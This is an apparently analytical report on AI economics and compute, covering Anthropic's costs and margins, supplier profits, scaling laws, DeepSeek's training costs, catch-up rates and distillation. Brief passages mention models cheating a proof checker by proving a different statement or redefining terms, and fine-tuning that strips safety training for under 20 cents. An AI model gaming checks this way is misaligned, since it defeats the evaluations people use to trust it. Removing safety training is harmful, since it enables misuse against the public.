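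Anthropic spent roughly $1.05 for each dollar of revenue in the first half of 2026, based on figures that Tom's Hardware compiled. It spent 55 cents on computing, of which about 15 cents went to answering paying customers' requests, at least 36 cents to training, research and internal use, and up to 4 cents to serving free users. Everything else, including staff, marketing and commissions for cloud companies that resell Claude, cost about 50 cents.

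To follow the 55 cents further takes several assumptions:

1. Anthropic rents all its computing from a cloud company that uses only Nvidia servers.
2. The cloud company keeps a quarter of the rent as profit. No company reported this number; it is an illustration.
3. Servers make up 60 percent of the cloud company's costs, as Epoch AI estimates for a large AI data centre.
4. All the server money goes to Nvidia, which has a gross margin of 75 percent, about what Nishball and colleagues think it aims for.
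5. Nvidia's own costs divide in the same way as the component costs of AI chips generally.

The cloud company then keeps 14 cents and spends 41, of which 25 go to Nvidia. Nvidia keeps nearly 19 cents before paying for its research and passes on about 6. Memory makers receive 4 of those, and TSMC and the remaining suppliers share 2. ASML gets a fraction of a cent, and only when chipmakers buy machines. Changing the second assumption does not alter the order much. Nvidia's gross profit is 25 cents if the cloud company keeps nothing and 15 cents if it keeps 40 percent of the rent.

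Treating training as an investment in future products, rather than a cost of current ones, makes a much bigger difference. The only computing cost left to trace is the 15 cents spent serving the customer, so Anthropic keeps 85 cents and Nvidia about 5. Under the first calculation, Nvidia did far better than Anthropic.

### Has profit moved to model developers?

Nishball and colleagues argued in May 2026 that infrastructure suppliers captured all the value in AI from 2023 to 2025, and that developers took over once agents, models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, began to work well in December 2025. Customers would pay more because an agent could do hours of skilled work for a few dollars. Meanwhile, the cost of producing answers fell sharply. On one open model, software improvements alone raised a chip's output about fourteenfold. Nvidia's latest servers produced about 17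 times as much per chip as the H100 in the same number format, at a total cost only 70 percent higher, so the same amount of text cost about 90 percent less to produce.

Nvidia and TSMC could have raised their prices to take more of this gain, but the analysts thought they had barely done so. The analysts estimated that Anthropic's gross margin on running its models had risen from 38 percent to more than 70 percent within months. They expected it to rise further because cheaper open-weight models were noticeably worse at professional work and no single laboratory had enough computing power to serve the whole market.

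SemiAnalysis sells research to investors and was spending on Claude at an annual rate of nearly $11 million, so it has reasons to favor the story. But Anthropic's prospectus, published almost six months later, supports the direction of the estimate. Tom's Hardware calculates that the share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers rose from 12 percent in the first half of 2025 to 85 percent a year later. Anthropic also made its first operating profit, $974 million, in the second quarter of 2026.

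The 85 percent gross margin leaves out the cloud companies' cut of Claude sales, which Anthropic counts as a marketing expense. Tom's Hardware puts the margin after partner fees and marketing at 66 percent. The newsletter OnlyCFO argues that a company whose models go out of date in months should also count some research spending as a cost of current sales. Counting half of it this way, a share the newsletter admits is arbitrary, lowers the gross margin for the first half of 2026 to about 55 percent.

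That improvement partly reversed in the third quarter. Revenue grew 47 percent to $17 billion, but Anthropic had to buy $5 billion of computing on short-term commitments, which cost significantly more than its long contracts, as The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026) reports. Figures from the investment-research company Sacra imply that computing took 58 cents of each dollar of revenue, up from 48 in the second quarter. Anthropic reported an operating loss of $567 million, but this exaggerates the reversal because it includes about $2 billion of charges for matching employees' charitable donations. Without those charges and share-based pay, the operating margin fell from 19 to 15 percent.

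Nishball and colleagues see the shortage of computing power as protecting developers' prices. The same shortage also lets the owners of computing power charge developers more, as they evidently did in the third quarter. The analysts' case is strong for each answer sold, because developers now earn a wide margin on it. It is weaker for the business as a whole, because developers have to spend most of that margin on the next model to stay in the market. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest computing deals would cost about $103 billion a year once fully delivered. That is more than twice the company's annual revenue at the second quarter's pace. Revenue growth may well cover the bill, but until it does, the suppliers' profits are more secure than the developers'.

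OpenAI's accounts show the same pattern. In 2025 it had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, and Cape Fear Advisors reports that close to half of those costs went to Microsoft. Microsoft, a supplier and major shareholder, therefore received more from OpenAI than OpenAI's customers paid OpenAI.

### Suppliers that invest, and customers that design chips

Some suppliers share in AI developers' gains by owning stakes in the companies. When Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC bought $26 billion of stock in a private placement, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Amazon and Google already held stakes worth more than $100 billion each at the offer price. Google therefore earns money from Anthropic as a cloud provider, chip designer and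 shareholder. A table of margins by layer shows only part of those earnings.

People worry that such financing is circular. For example, a chip company with a 75 percent gross margin might buy $1 billion of a developer's shares, and the developer might spend the money on the company's chips. The chip company would report $1 billion of sales, but it would in effect have exchanged chips that cost $250 million to make for shares priced at $1 billion. This is an excellent trade if the developer prospers, but if the developer fails, the shares become worthless and the sales stop at the same time. Outsiders may also mistake the chip company's own money for independent demand.

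Anthropic's risk lies more in the roughly $895 billion it has committed to purchases and leases than in the $26 billion, which equals about 3 percent of that sum. The company had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments before the sale. Muppidi and Hirsch point out in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business* that many customers can cut their spending at any time. Five of them provided about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Some of Anthropic's contracts are flexible, such as one with SpaceX that it can leave from 2027 at 90 days' notice, but it has to honour many of the others even if its customers leave.

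Cloud companies also avoid Nvidia's full margin by designing their own accelerators, such as Amazon's Trainium and Google's tensor processing unit (TPU), which Google develops with the chip company Broadcom. Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, about 65 percent more than in the second, according to Epoch AI. This corresponds to merging the two stages in the double-marginalisation example, because a cloud company that designs its own chips no longer pays the chip supplier's full markup. It still pays Broadcom or another partner and depends on outside suppliers for memory and fabrication. Profit moves from Nvidia to the cloud companies and their partners, while suppliers further upstream sell to both sides.

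At the other end of the chain, an application firm keeps what its users pay, minus what it spends on models and its other costs. If a firm spends half its revenue on Claude and the cost of each task falls by 40 percent, the reduction Anthropic claims for its Opus 5.5 model, the firm gains 20 cents for each dollar of revenue. It keeps that gain only until a competitor passes the saving on to customers. That competitor may be the model's developer. Nishball and colleagues note that Anthropic, short of computing power, blocked some outside tools, such as OpenClaw, from using its subscriptions.

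Application firms have some protection. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) estimates that a lead on benchmarks halves in six to twelve months, whereas switching costs last. That claim is about Anthropic's corporate customers, but it should apply equally to an accounting program that a company has spent a year connecting to its records. The program's maker can replace the model inside it without customers noticing much. A firm whose product is a thin layer over another company's chatbot probably cannot keep its profit margin for long.

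### What competition authorities can reach

Competition law deals with how a company gains and uses market power, and a high profit margin is not in itself an offence in the United States. Authorities can act against mergers, collusion and practices that shut out rivals, such as forcing customers to buy two products together. The OECD reports that enforcement against AI computing companies has been limited so far, though some investigations are under way. It warns that companies can extend their power through partnerships, or by hiring a rival's key staff instead of buying the rival, without reaching the thresholds for reporting a merger.

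Anthropic's strategic business partners mostly hold a class of shares without voting rights, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Such holdings make it hard for an authority to establish a change of control, even when the shareholder also supplies the computing power the company needs to operate. The US Federal Trade Commission has studied Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and those of Amazon and Google with Anthropic, and its staff published a report in January 2025. A study can reveal contract terms, but the Commission would have to bring a case to change them.

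The possibility of an antitrust case may still affect prices. Nishball and colleagues say that Nvidia sells its accelerators to different kinds of customer at similar prices. They suggest it has more freedom to vary the price of memory, which doesn't raise the same antitrust concern. If they are right, the law restrains how Nvidia prices its accelerators, but Nvidia takes the margin on memory instead.

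If memory is expensive because factories are full, the remedy is to build more factories, since no authority can end a shortage by order. The OECD lists public investment in computing among the policies that competition agencies might recommend. Prosecutors would have a role only if the manufacturers had agreed to hold back supply.

### Profit, means and motive

Nvidia has the money to reduce risk and can refuse to sell to a buyer. But it earns more by selling more chips, and when someone misuses a model, the victims usually have no connection to the company that made the hardware. Cloud companies are closer to how AI is used and can close an account. Those that own shares in a developer have some reason to care whether its models cause a scandal, but at least as much reason to want it to rent more machines. Application firms know the most about what their own users are doing, but many of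 them have the least money to spend on reducing risk.

Developers have the most direct means, because they decide what to train, how to test it and when to release it. Their motives are mixed. Anthropic's legal form requires it to balance shareholders' financial interests with the interests of people its conduct affects and with the responsible development of AI. A trust whose members have no financial interest in the company elects most of its directors. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that on the day of the listing, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to take as long as necessary over training and deployment and not to bend to business pressure. thezvi, however, reads the prospectus as a sign that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators but will not slow down unless the whole industry does.

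Anthropic could afford to wait a while. It owes $69.8 billion in commitments over twelve months, so three months' payments come to about $17 billion, less than a seventh of the cash it held at the end of September. Its existing models would also keep earning money. The greater harm would come from losing customers to a rival with a newer model, since most of its revenue depends on models released within the previous six months. Public shareholders cannot force the choice either way, because the seven co-founders control 50.1 percent of the vote on most matters.

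## How far does frontier capability depend on frontier compute?

Developers use compute for experiments on how to train a model, for the final training run that produces the model they release, and for inference. Compute thresholds usually count the final run, but that run takes less than half of research compute at the few developers with public figures. Most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a list of the institute's publications. MiniMax and Z.ai also spent less than half of their research compute budgets on final runs.

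A final training run uses thousands of connected chips for weeks or months. Experiments are mostly smaller and can run on scattered clusters, but a developer needs to run them continually. A chip shortage can therefore stop one of these activities while barely affecting the other.

### From compute to performance

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training takes about six operations for each parameter and each token, so a model with N parameters trained on D tokens needs

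C = 6 × N × D

operations. Meta trained Llama 2 70B, which has 70 billion parameters, on 2 trillion tokens, which comes to 8.4 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP.

Scaling laws are formulas, fitted to past training runs, that predict how much a model improves as it grows. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, start from this family of formulas. One version, which Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022, is

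L = F + a/N<sup>α</sup> + b/D<sup>β</sup>

L is the model's error in predicting the next token, and F is the error that would remain no matter how large the model became. The middle term shrinks as developers add parameters, and the last term shrinks as they add text, so a developer who increases only one soon gains very little.

Simpler scaling laws relate error directly to compute. If error falls by 11 percent each time compute rises tenfold, halving it takes six tenfold increases, or a million times the compute. This is why developers measure progress in multiples of compute, and why they can compare two training methods on small models to forecast which will do better at full size.

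### How large the largest runs are

Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 percent range of four to six. The largest training run it knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, fifty times the European Union's threshold. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each doing 10<sup>15</sup> useful operations a second, would take 58 days to complete that run.

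No developer has published the training compute of its closed frontier models of 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1. Extending the trend by a year from Grok 4 would give 2.5 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, but better models do not always come from larger training runs. Epoch AI explains that OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model. In post-training, a developer takes a model that can already predict text and rewards it for good answers.

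The trend may also be hard to sustain. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If training runs grow fivefold a year, the largest run has to double its share of the new computing power each year or last longer.

### How much of the difference compute explains

Mertens and colleagues collected data on 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and corrected them for guessing. Most of the models came from a public leaderboard of open models. For large closed models they relied on outside estimates of compute. They then fitted the equation

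ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(C) + period + developer + model

where y is the score as a fraction. The left side is the log-odds of a correct answer. Ten times the compute adds 0.79, which multiplies the odds by 2.2, so a model that scored 50 percent would score 69 and one that scored 90 would score 95. The period term captures improvements available to everyone, and the developer term captures what Mertens and colleagues call secret sauce, meaning methods and data that one company has and others lack. The model term is whatever remains.

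Dividing any of these effects by 0.79 and raising 10 to the result converts it into a multiple of compute. Microsoft's effect of 1.41 becomes a factor of about 60, so its models did as well as those of small developers that used about 60 times the compute. Progress shared by all developers between the first and last periods had the same effect as using 7.5 times the compute.

Across all 809 models, compute explained 32 percent of the variation in scores, and developers' own methods explained 14 to 18 percent. Nearly half of the variation was specific to individual models. Among the ten major developers, compute explained 45 percent. The estimates for top models cover one model at each end of the period. Compute accounted for 77 percent of the estimated performance of Llama 2 70B and 88 percent of that of GPT-4.5. The log-odds rose by 2.5 between the two models, while the growth in compute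 alone would have raised them by 2.9.

These percentages make the result at the frontier look more certain than it is. It depends heavily on the compute estimate for GPT-4.5, which the paper puts at 10<sup>27.6</sup> FLOP, eight times the largest training run known to Epoch AI. If GPT-4.5 used no more compute than Grok 4, the contribution of compute falls from 2.9 points to 2.2. Compute also helped less among the larger models of major developers, where a tenfold increase added only 0.47 points. With both changes, compute explains about 1.3 of the 2.5 points. That is still half the gain, but better methods could then explain far more of it than the original estimate allows.

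The evidence that the leading closed laboratories have better proprietary techniques is also weak. The estimates imply that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used compute roughly nine to thirteen times as efficiently as small developers, but the margins of error are so wide that they could have no advantage. The study's main analysis also excludes reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. When the ten reasoning models with available data were included, compute explained less of the progress at the frontier but was still the largest factor.

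### DeepSeek's $5.6 million training run

The best-known case for cheap frontier training is DeepSeek's V3, an open-weight model released in December 2024. DeepSeek's technical report said training took 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, that would cost $5.576 million. The company used 2,048 chips, so training would have taken a little under two months.

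DeepSeek's figure covered the main training on 14.8 trillion tokens, an extension to longer documents, and post-training. DeepSeek said that it left out earlier research and experiments, and it also excluded salaries and the price of the chips. At an illustrative $30,000 each, 2,048 chips would cost $61 million. Accounts from other Chinese developers give an idea of the missing research costs. Epoch AI found that Z.ai spent $183 million on research and training compute in half a year, 33 times DeepSeek's figure, and that MiniMax spent $142 million in nine months, 25 times DeepSeek's figure.

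Within its limits, though, the figure is credible. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token, a design called a mixture of experts. The formula 6 × N × D then gives 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Over the reported hours, that is 3.3 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second for each chip, which is an ordinary rate, about a sixth of the H800's rated speed in 8-bit arithmetic.

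Mertens and colleagues put V3 at 10<sup>25.8</sup> FLOP, which is what the formula gives when N includes all 671 billion parameters. To reach that total, each chip would have had to run at about three times its maximum speed. The paper therefore probably understates DeepSeek's efficiency, which it puts at only 2.3 times that of small developers. The error also weakens a check on the main result. When the researchers dropped the closed models whose compute had only been estimated by outsiders, V3 became the top model, and they attributed 1.5 points of its improvement over Llama 2 to compute. With the lower total, compute accounts for about 0.5 points of a 1.8-point gain.

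DeepSeek's V3 got close to the frontier with less than a hundredth of Grok 4's compute, but it did not match the best model. It scored 73 percent, while GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released two months later, scored 85 percent. At the rates in the regression, even a very efficient developer would need 8 to 31 times V3's compute to close that gap, or roughly $40 million to $170 million at DeepSeek's rental price.

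DeepSeek's next major model, R1, added reasoning to V3, and the company later reported that this step took only another $294,000 of computing. Its models since then have stayed near the frontier without overtaking it. In May 2026, Epoch AI described open-weight models like DeepSeek's as not too far behind. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* identifies Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, as the most capable open model by then. DeepSeek had fewer and weaker chips than its American rivals, partly because of export controls, so its record does not settle how well its researchers would have done with more and better chips.

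### Researchers, data and training environments

The companies with the most compute do not always have the best models. Google owns the most, yet in May 2026 Epoch AI judged Google DeepMind to be behind OpenAI and Anthropic in agentic coding. Anthropic had reached the top two after spending just over 40 percent as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2024 and 2025. Meta was still trying to catch up in May 2026, although at the end of 2025 it owned more AI compute than OpenAI rented. But only part of that compute went to Meta's AI laboratory. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, personally tried to recruit leading researchers and offered them enormous pay packages.

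Salaries are a fairly small part of developers' budgets. Staff accounted for 15 percent of expenses at MiniMax and 23 percent at Z.ai, while compute accounted for around three-fifths at each. But a developer with money can order more chips more easily than it can find people who have already trained a frontier model. Those people can also change employers and take much of what they know with them, so know-how is hard for a government to guard, however scarce it is.

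Compute and skill also depend on each other. Even after allowing for compute, date and developer, Mertens and colleagues found a 41-fold difference in efficiency between models at the 90th and 10th percentiles. Some of this difference reflects specialisation, since a model built for one task may do badly on a general exam. Some probably reflects bad guesses. Good researchers make fewer bad guesses, and a developer with more compute can recover from more of them.

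Better data can replace some compute, but the data may itself come from a larger model. Microsoft, the second most efficient developer in the regression, trained its small Phi models partly on text generated by larger models. Nvidia, which ranked narrowly first, made its Minitron 4B by cutting down a model with 15 billion parameters and retraining what was left on the larger model's outputs. Minitron is the basis for the paper's finding that the compute a major developer needed to reach a score of 15 percent fell 50-fold. The paper's compute total for Minitron matches the retraining alone, and a developer starting without the larger model would have needed far more.

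Developers also need training environments, which are simulated tasks with an automatic check of whether the model succeeded. These are easiest to build where a computer can check the answer, as in programming and formal mathematics, but checking can be hard even there. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), a test of mathematical research, lists ways a model might cheat a proof checker, such as proving a different statement or redefining a term so that the conjecture becomes trivial. Two problems were removed from an earlier test in July 2026 because its checking programs could not recognise correct solutions reliably enough. If a developer trained a model with a flawed checker, it would reward the wrong behaviour, and extra compute would only reinforce that behaviour.

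In some fields, compute is not the main obstacle, as Epoch AI concluded in 2025 about robots that handle objects. In AI research itself, compute may start to replace skilled labour. Epoch AI reports that the value of OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents was recently doubling about every month. That measures use rather than useful research output, but if the agents do useful research, more chips would partly make up for a shortage of researchers.

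### Paying for better answers

After training, users can still get more from a model by letting it work longer or try repeatedly. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>

If a model has a one in three chance of solving a problem on each attempt, three independent attempts give it a 70 percent chance of solving it at least once. If it has no chance of solving the problem, more attempts won't help. The user also needs a way to recognise the right answer among several plausible ones.

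Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a set of 68 unsolved problems posed or popularised by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing Erdős's problems, chose them for their difficulty and interest. Models had to write their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Epoch AI gave five models one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two. The other four, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5, solved none. The main run cost roughly $20,000.

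Epoch AI then gave Astra larger budgets and more attempts, which brought its total to five solved problems. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000. The first two solutions cost about $10,000 each, counting failures, and the next three about $67,000 each. Each successful attempt cost between $47 and $1,384. The cheapest successes on the five problems cost $1,586 in total, less than one percent of what Epoch AI spent, and the rest went on failures and on solving the same problems again.

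That ratio is a reason to be cautious about other reported costs. OpenAI says in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that the tokens needed to find its solutions to ten open problems would cost roughly $2,000 at the prices of its Sol model. thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, objects that this figure leaves out failed attempts and the cost of developing Astra. Adamczewski and Bloom call such results "a numerator without a denominator". Like DeepSeek's $5.6 million, the $2,000 may be accurate for the successful part of the work and still badly understate the cost of the whole.

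Extra spending on inference did not make up for weaker training, at least at $300 a problem. Astra solved one of its first two problems in all six attempts and the other in all four, so luck is unlikely to explain why the other four models failed on both. Nobody has reported testing those models at thousands of dollars a problem. The test may also underrate all five models, because a model can find an argument and then fail to write it in Lean. When an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem, its proof was 18 pages long and the Lean version was 1.2 million lines.

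Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) records that people and AI systems had solved 17 of its 68 problems by 29 October 2026. Many of the solutions came from an OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs. Outsiders cannot tell how much of that increase came from a better model and how much from larger budgets.

### How many copies can run at once

Having a capable model and having a million copies of it at work are very different things. A chip that runs a model must hold the weights in memory, along with a record of what each agent has read and done so far. Suppose a rack of 72 Nvidia GB300 chips has 20 terabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the weights take up one terabyte, and each agent's record takes 20 gigabytes. The rack can then hold

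(20,000 − 1,000) / 20 = 950

agents. Halving the size of the weights makes room for only 25 more, while halving the records doubles the number. Speed lowers the practical limit, because the chips have to read the weights and records from memory again and again as they produce text.

Agents make heavy use of this memory. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* reports that agents on the platform OpenRouter used about five times as many tokens as people did in August 2026, and that more than 85 percent of the agents' tokens were stored material they were rereading. Rereading costs much less than processing new text, but the stored material still occupies memory. The manufacturer Micron expects memory shortages to worsen in 2027 and 2028.

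Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million frontier-model agents at once, or billions if they used efficient open models. The range is wide because an agent's needs depend on the model, the length of its task and the speed required. Estimates also depend heavily on the method. Epoch AI's earlier article *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimated about 7 million for OpenAI alone in 2025, but about 100,000 if a worker needs as much computing as a human brain. It also warned that these digital workers could do only some of what people do.

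H100-equivalents measure chips by arithmetic speed, which misses part of the growth in capacity to run AI agents. Epoch AI has built another index for agents that carry a record of about 262,000 tokens and add about 1,000 with each request. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT, gives the results. Between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, the world's capacity to run such agents grew 4.6-fold, while arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold. One GB300 could do as much of this work as eight of Nvidia's older H200s. These figures are calculated limits, and GB300 chips reached only about half of theirs in a test with the open model Kimi K3. Epoch AI expects growth to slow because the next generation of Nvidia chips should increase capacity per chip 2.2-fold.

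### Getting there first, or running it at scale

A developer trying to be the first to reach a capability has to pay for failed experiments as well as the successful run. More efficient methods lower the cost, but competitors usually spend the savings on a better model. Staying at the frontier therefore nearly requires large amounts of compute, though Meta's experience suggests that compute alone is not enough. Repeating an old achievement is much easier. In December 2025, less than three years after OpenAI released GPT-4, Epoch AI calculated that the largest data centre could complete more than twenty GPT-4-sized training runs a month.

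Running a model at scale takes a lot of compute, however the developer obtained the model. At 950 agents to a rack, 33 million agents would need about 35,000 racks, or 2.5 million chips, which only the largest cloud companies and laboratories could hope to assemble. A group that wants a thousand agents needs only about one rack, which it could rent for a few weeks if it had the weights. Control over chips therefore gives a government more power to keep a rival from using AI across its economy or army than to keep a small group from using a capable model.

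## How fast does a capability spread once one developer has it?

A group that can rent a rack of chips still needs a model to run on it. It can pay to use someone else's model, train its own, or get hold of a finished model's weights. Downloading a terabyte of weights over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes a little over two hours, while a developer that starts from scratch with a hundredth of the leader's compute may need one to four years to catch up.

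### Paid access and published methods

Paid access is the quickest way for most people to get a new capability. Once a developer opens a model to customers, anyone it accepts can use it for the price of a subscription or a few dollars of tokens. The developer keeps the weights, so it can filter requests and watch for misuse. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a model, meaning train it further on their own examples, which gives up more control than it may seem to. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers undermined the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten examples, for less than 20 cents.

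Published methods are nearly free to read, but a developer that wants to use them still has to pay for a training run and usually learns little about the experiments that failed. Leading developers also publish less than they used to. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, point out that OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. They thought that new methods were by then spreading mainly through employees who change companies.

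### The two effects of cheaper training

A follower can also train its own model later, when training costs less. Costs fall because a dollar buys more operations each year, and because better methods and data reduce the number of operations a model needs. Pilz and colleagues call this combination compute efficiency. They report that training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, which works out to nearly a fourfold fall each year.

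Greater efficiency lets more developers afford a given level of performance (the access effect). It also lets every developer, including the one with the largest budget, get more performance for the same money (the performance effect). A capability therefore spreads to other developers while the leader moves on to the next one.

Suppose a leader trains with 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP and a follower with 10<sup>25</sup>, and methods improve sixfold a year for both. After 2.6 years, the follower can match the leader's original model. But the leader has the same improved methods, so it is still a hundred times ahead if neither has changed its compute. If the leader instead raises its compute fivefold a year, roughly the rate at which the largest training runs have grown so far, and the follower's stays the same, the leader's advantage grows to about 6,300-fold.

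A larger compute advantage helps little where performance has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99 percent accuracy in the early 2000s, and extra spending since then has barely improved them. But in direct competition, even a tiny lead can be very valuable. A trading firm slightly faster than its rivals can take most of the profit.

Pilz and colleagues expect most dangerous capabilities to appear first at the developers that spend most on compute. That leaves time to prepare defences before others catch up, provided the leader notices the capability and tells someone. How much time there is depends mainly on how fast efficiency improves.

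### Catching up from a hundred times behind

If methods improve by a factor of g each year, a follower whose compute stays constant closes a hundredfold gap in

t = ln(100) / ln(g)

years. Barnett's range for g, from 3 to 60, comes from studies that measured different things.

The figure of 3 comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), a statistical analysis of about 230 models. It estimated that the compute needed to predict text equally well halved every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a nearly threefold improvement each year. Even this may be too high. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) mentions a critique by Whitfill, who argued that a correlation between models' compute and their measured efficiency had inflated the total gain by about a factor of ten. Spread over the whole period, that correction lowers the annual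 rate to about 2.2. But the 2024 study left out post-training, which has contributed a great deal since 2023.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrived at 6. They combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one capability score. To separate compute from method, they looked at three families of Meta's Llama models, since Meta had trained the models within each family in the same way. On average, capability rose by 0.168 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of compute. Frontier models had improved by a further 0.297 points a year that compute could not explain, and

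e<sup>0.297/0.168</sup> ≈ 6

The estimate depends heavily on which family is used. Two families give 4 and 5, the third gives 20, and the full uncertainty range is 1 (no progress) to 50.

The figures of 16 and 60 both come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI. Using models from 2023 to 2025, the post measures how quickly the smallest amount of training compute used to reach each level of performance fell. The results for individual levels ranged from twofold to 30,000-fold a year, with a median of 16 and a weighted average of 57. The post describes its analysis as quick and possibly mistaken, and forecasts a rate of 20 for the following year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 200.

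A critic replied that developers probably tune newer models more closely to the tests, and that reasoning models shift some of the cost from training to use. The critic still predicted that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance would fall about thirteenfold in the year to September 2026.

| Improvement in methods per year | Source | Years to close a hundredfold gap in compute | Years if chips also get cheaper |
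|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 4.2 | 3.2 |
| 6 times | Ho and colleagues | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| 16 times | MIRI, median | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| 60 times | MIRI, weighted average | 1.1 | 1.0 |

The last column applies to a follower with a fixed dollar budget and assumes that each dollar buys 1.4 times as many operations each year as the year before.

The lower rates describe progress in training a model independently, while the higher ones describe how soon somebody matches an earlier score by any means, including learning from the stronger model's outputs. The higher rates are therefore more relevant to how fast an existing capability spreads. Most published estimates are closer to the low end. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives 2 to 6 times a year, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post, quotes an estimate of about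 3 for open models after allowing for cheaper hardware.

These estimates are all uncertain. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Epoch AI warns that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change certain estimates by nearly a factor of ten. It also suspects that most of the gain comes from better data. If so, a follower learns less than it might hope from reading about a new architecture, but it can get some of the better data by collecting a stronger model's answers.

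### Distillation and the dispute of 2026

A developer that distils a stronger model trains its own model on the stronger one's answers. It pays for those answers and for a training run that can be much smaller than the one behind the stronger model. The resulting model tends to be good at whatever the developer's questions covered and weaker elsewhere, because the developer never sees the stronger model's weights. Distillation requires a stronger model to learn from, so it can help a developer catch up with the leader but doesn't give it a way to overtake.

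In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude without permission. It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with the model. The same month, OpenAI made a similar accusation against DeepSeek to a US House committee. Outsiders cannot check Anthropic's figures, which come from its own records, and Anthropic competes with all three companies.

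If each exchange produced 1,000 tokens, the total would be 16 billion, about a thousandth of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek trained V3. That is far too little text to replace the main training of a large model, but it could still be very useful in post-training, which takes much less data. At an illustrative $20 per million tokens, the answers would have cost $320,000. If the accusation is true, it would explain part of how Chinese developers stay close to the frontier, but they would still have needed capable models of their own to start with.

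OpenAI had earlier suggested, in 2025, that DeepSeek had learned from its models. DeepSeek's researchers then told reviewers for *Nature* that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples written by OpenAI's models, but accepted that web pages used to train the underlying model might contain text from other companies' AI systems. Their denial does not cover Claude or the training of Moonshot's and MiniMax's models.

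American efforts to limit distillation may slow Chinese developers, but it will be hard to measure by how much. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times relayed a CNBC report in November 2026 that these efforts, together with tighter access to Nvidia chips, could widen the gap between leading American and Chinese models through 2027. Industry analyst Xiang Ligang agreed in an interview with the newspaper that the gap could last, citing the high cost of large training clusters. If both restrictions tighten at once, observers will not be able to tell from a wider gap which of them caused it.

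### Copying the weights, and shrinking them

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the size of its training budget no longer protects its lead. Followers get the same file whether they have half the leader's compute or a millionth of it, and they can train away the model's safety behaviour. The weights do not come with the training data, the engineers who made the model, or any later version, so a follower that wants to improve on the model needs its own data and engineers. Any follower also needs chips to run the model.

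Theft also produces a copy of the model, but the thief has to break into a well-defended company or recruit someone inside it, and may lack the software that the developer uses to run the model efficiently. Pilz and colleagues say competitors, states and major terrorist groups might try. For a state that is years behind in training, a successful theft could take far less money and effort than developing the model itself, though the state would have to steal again to keep up.

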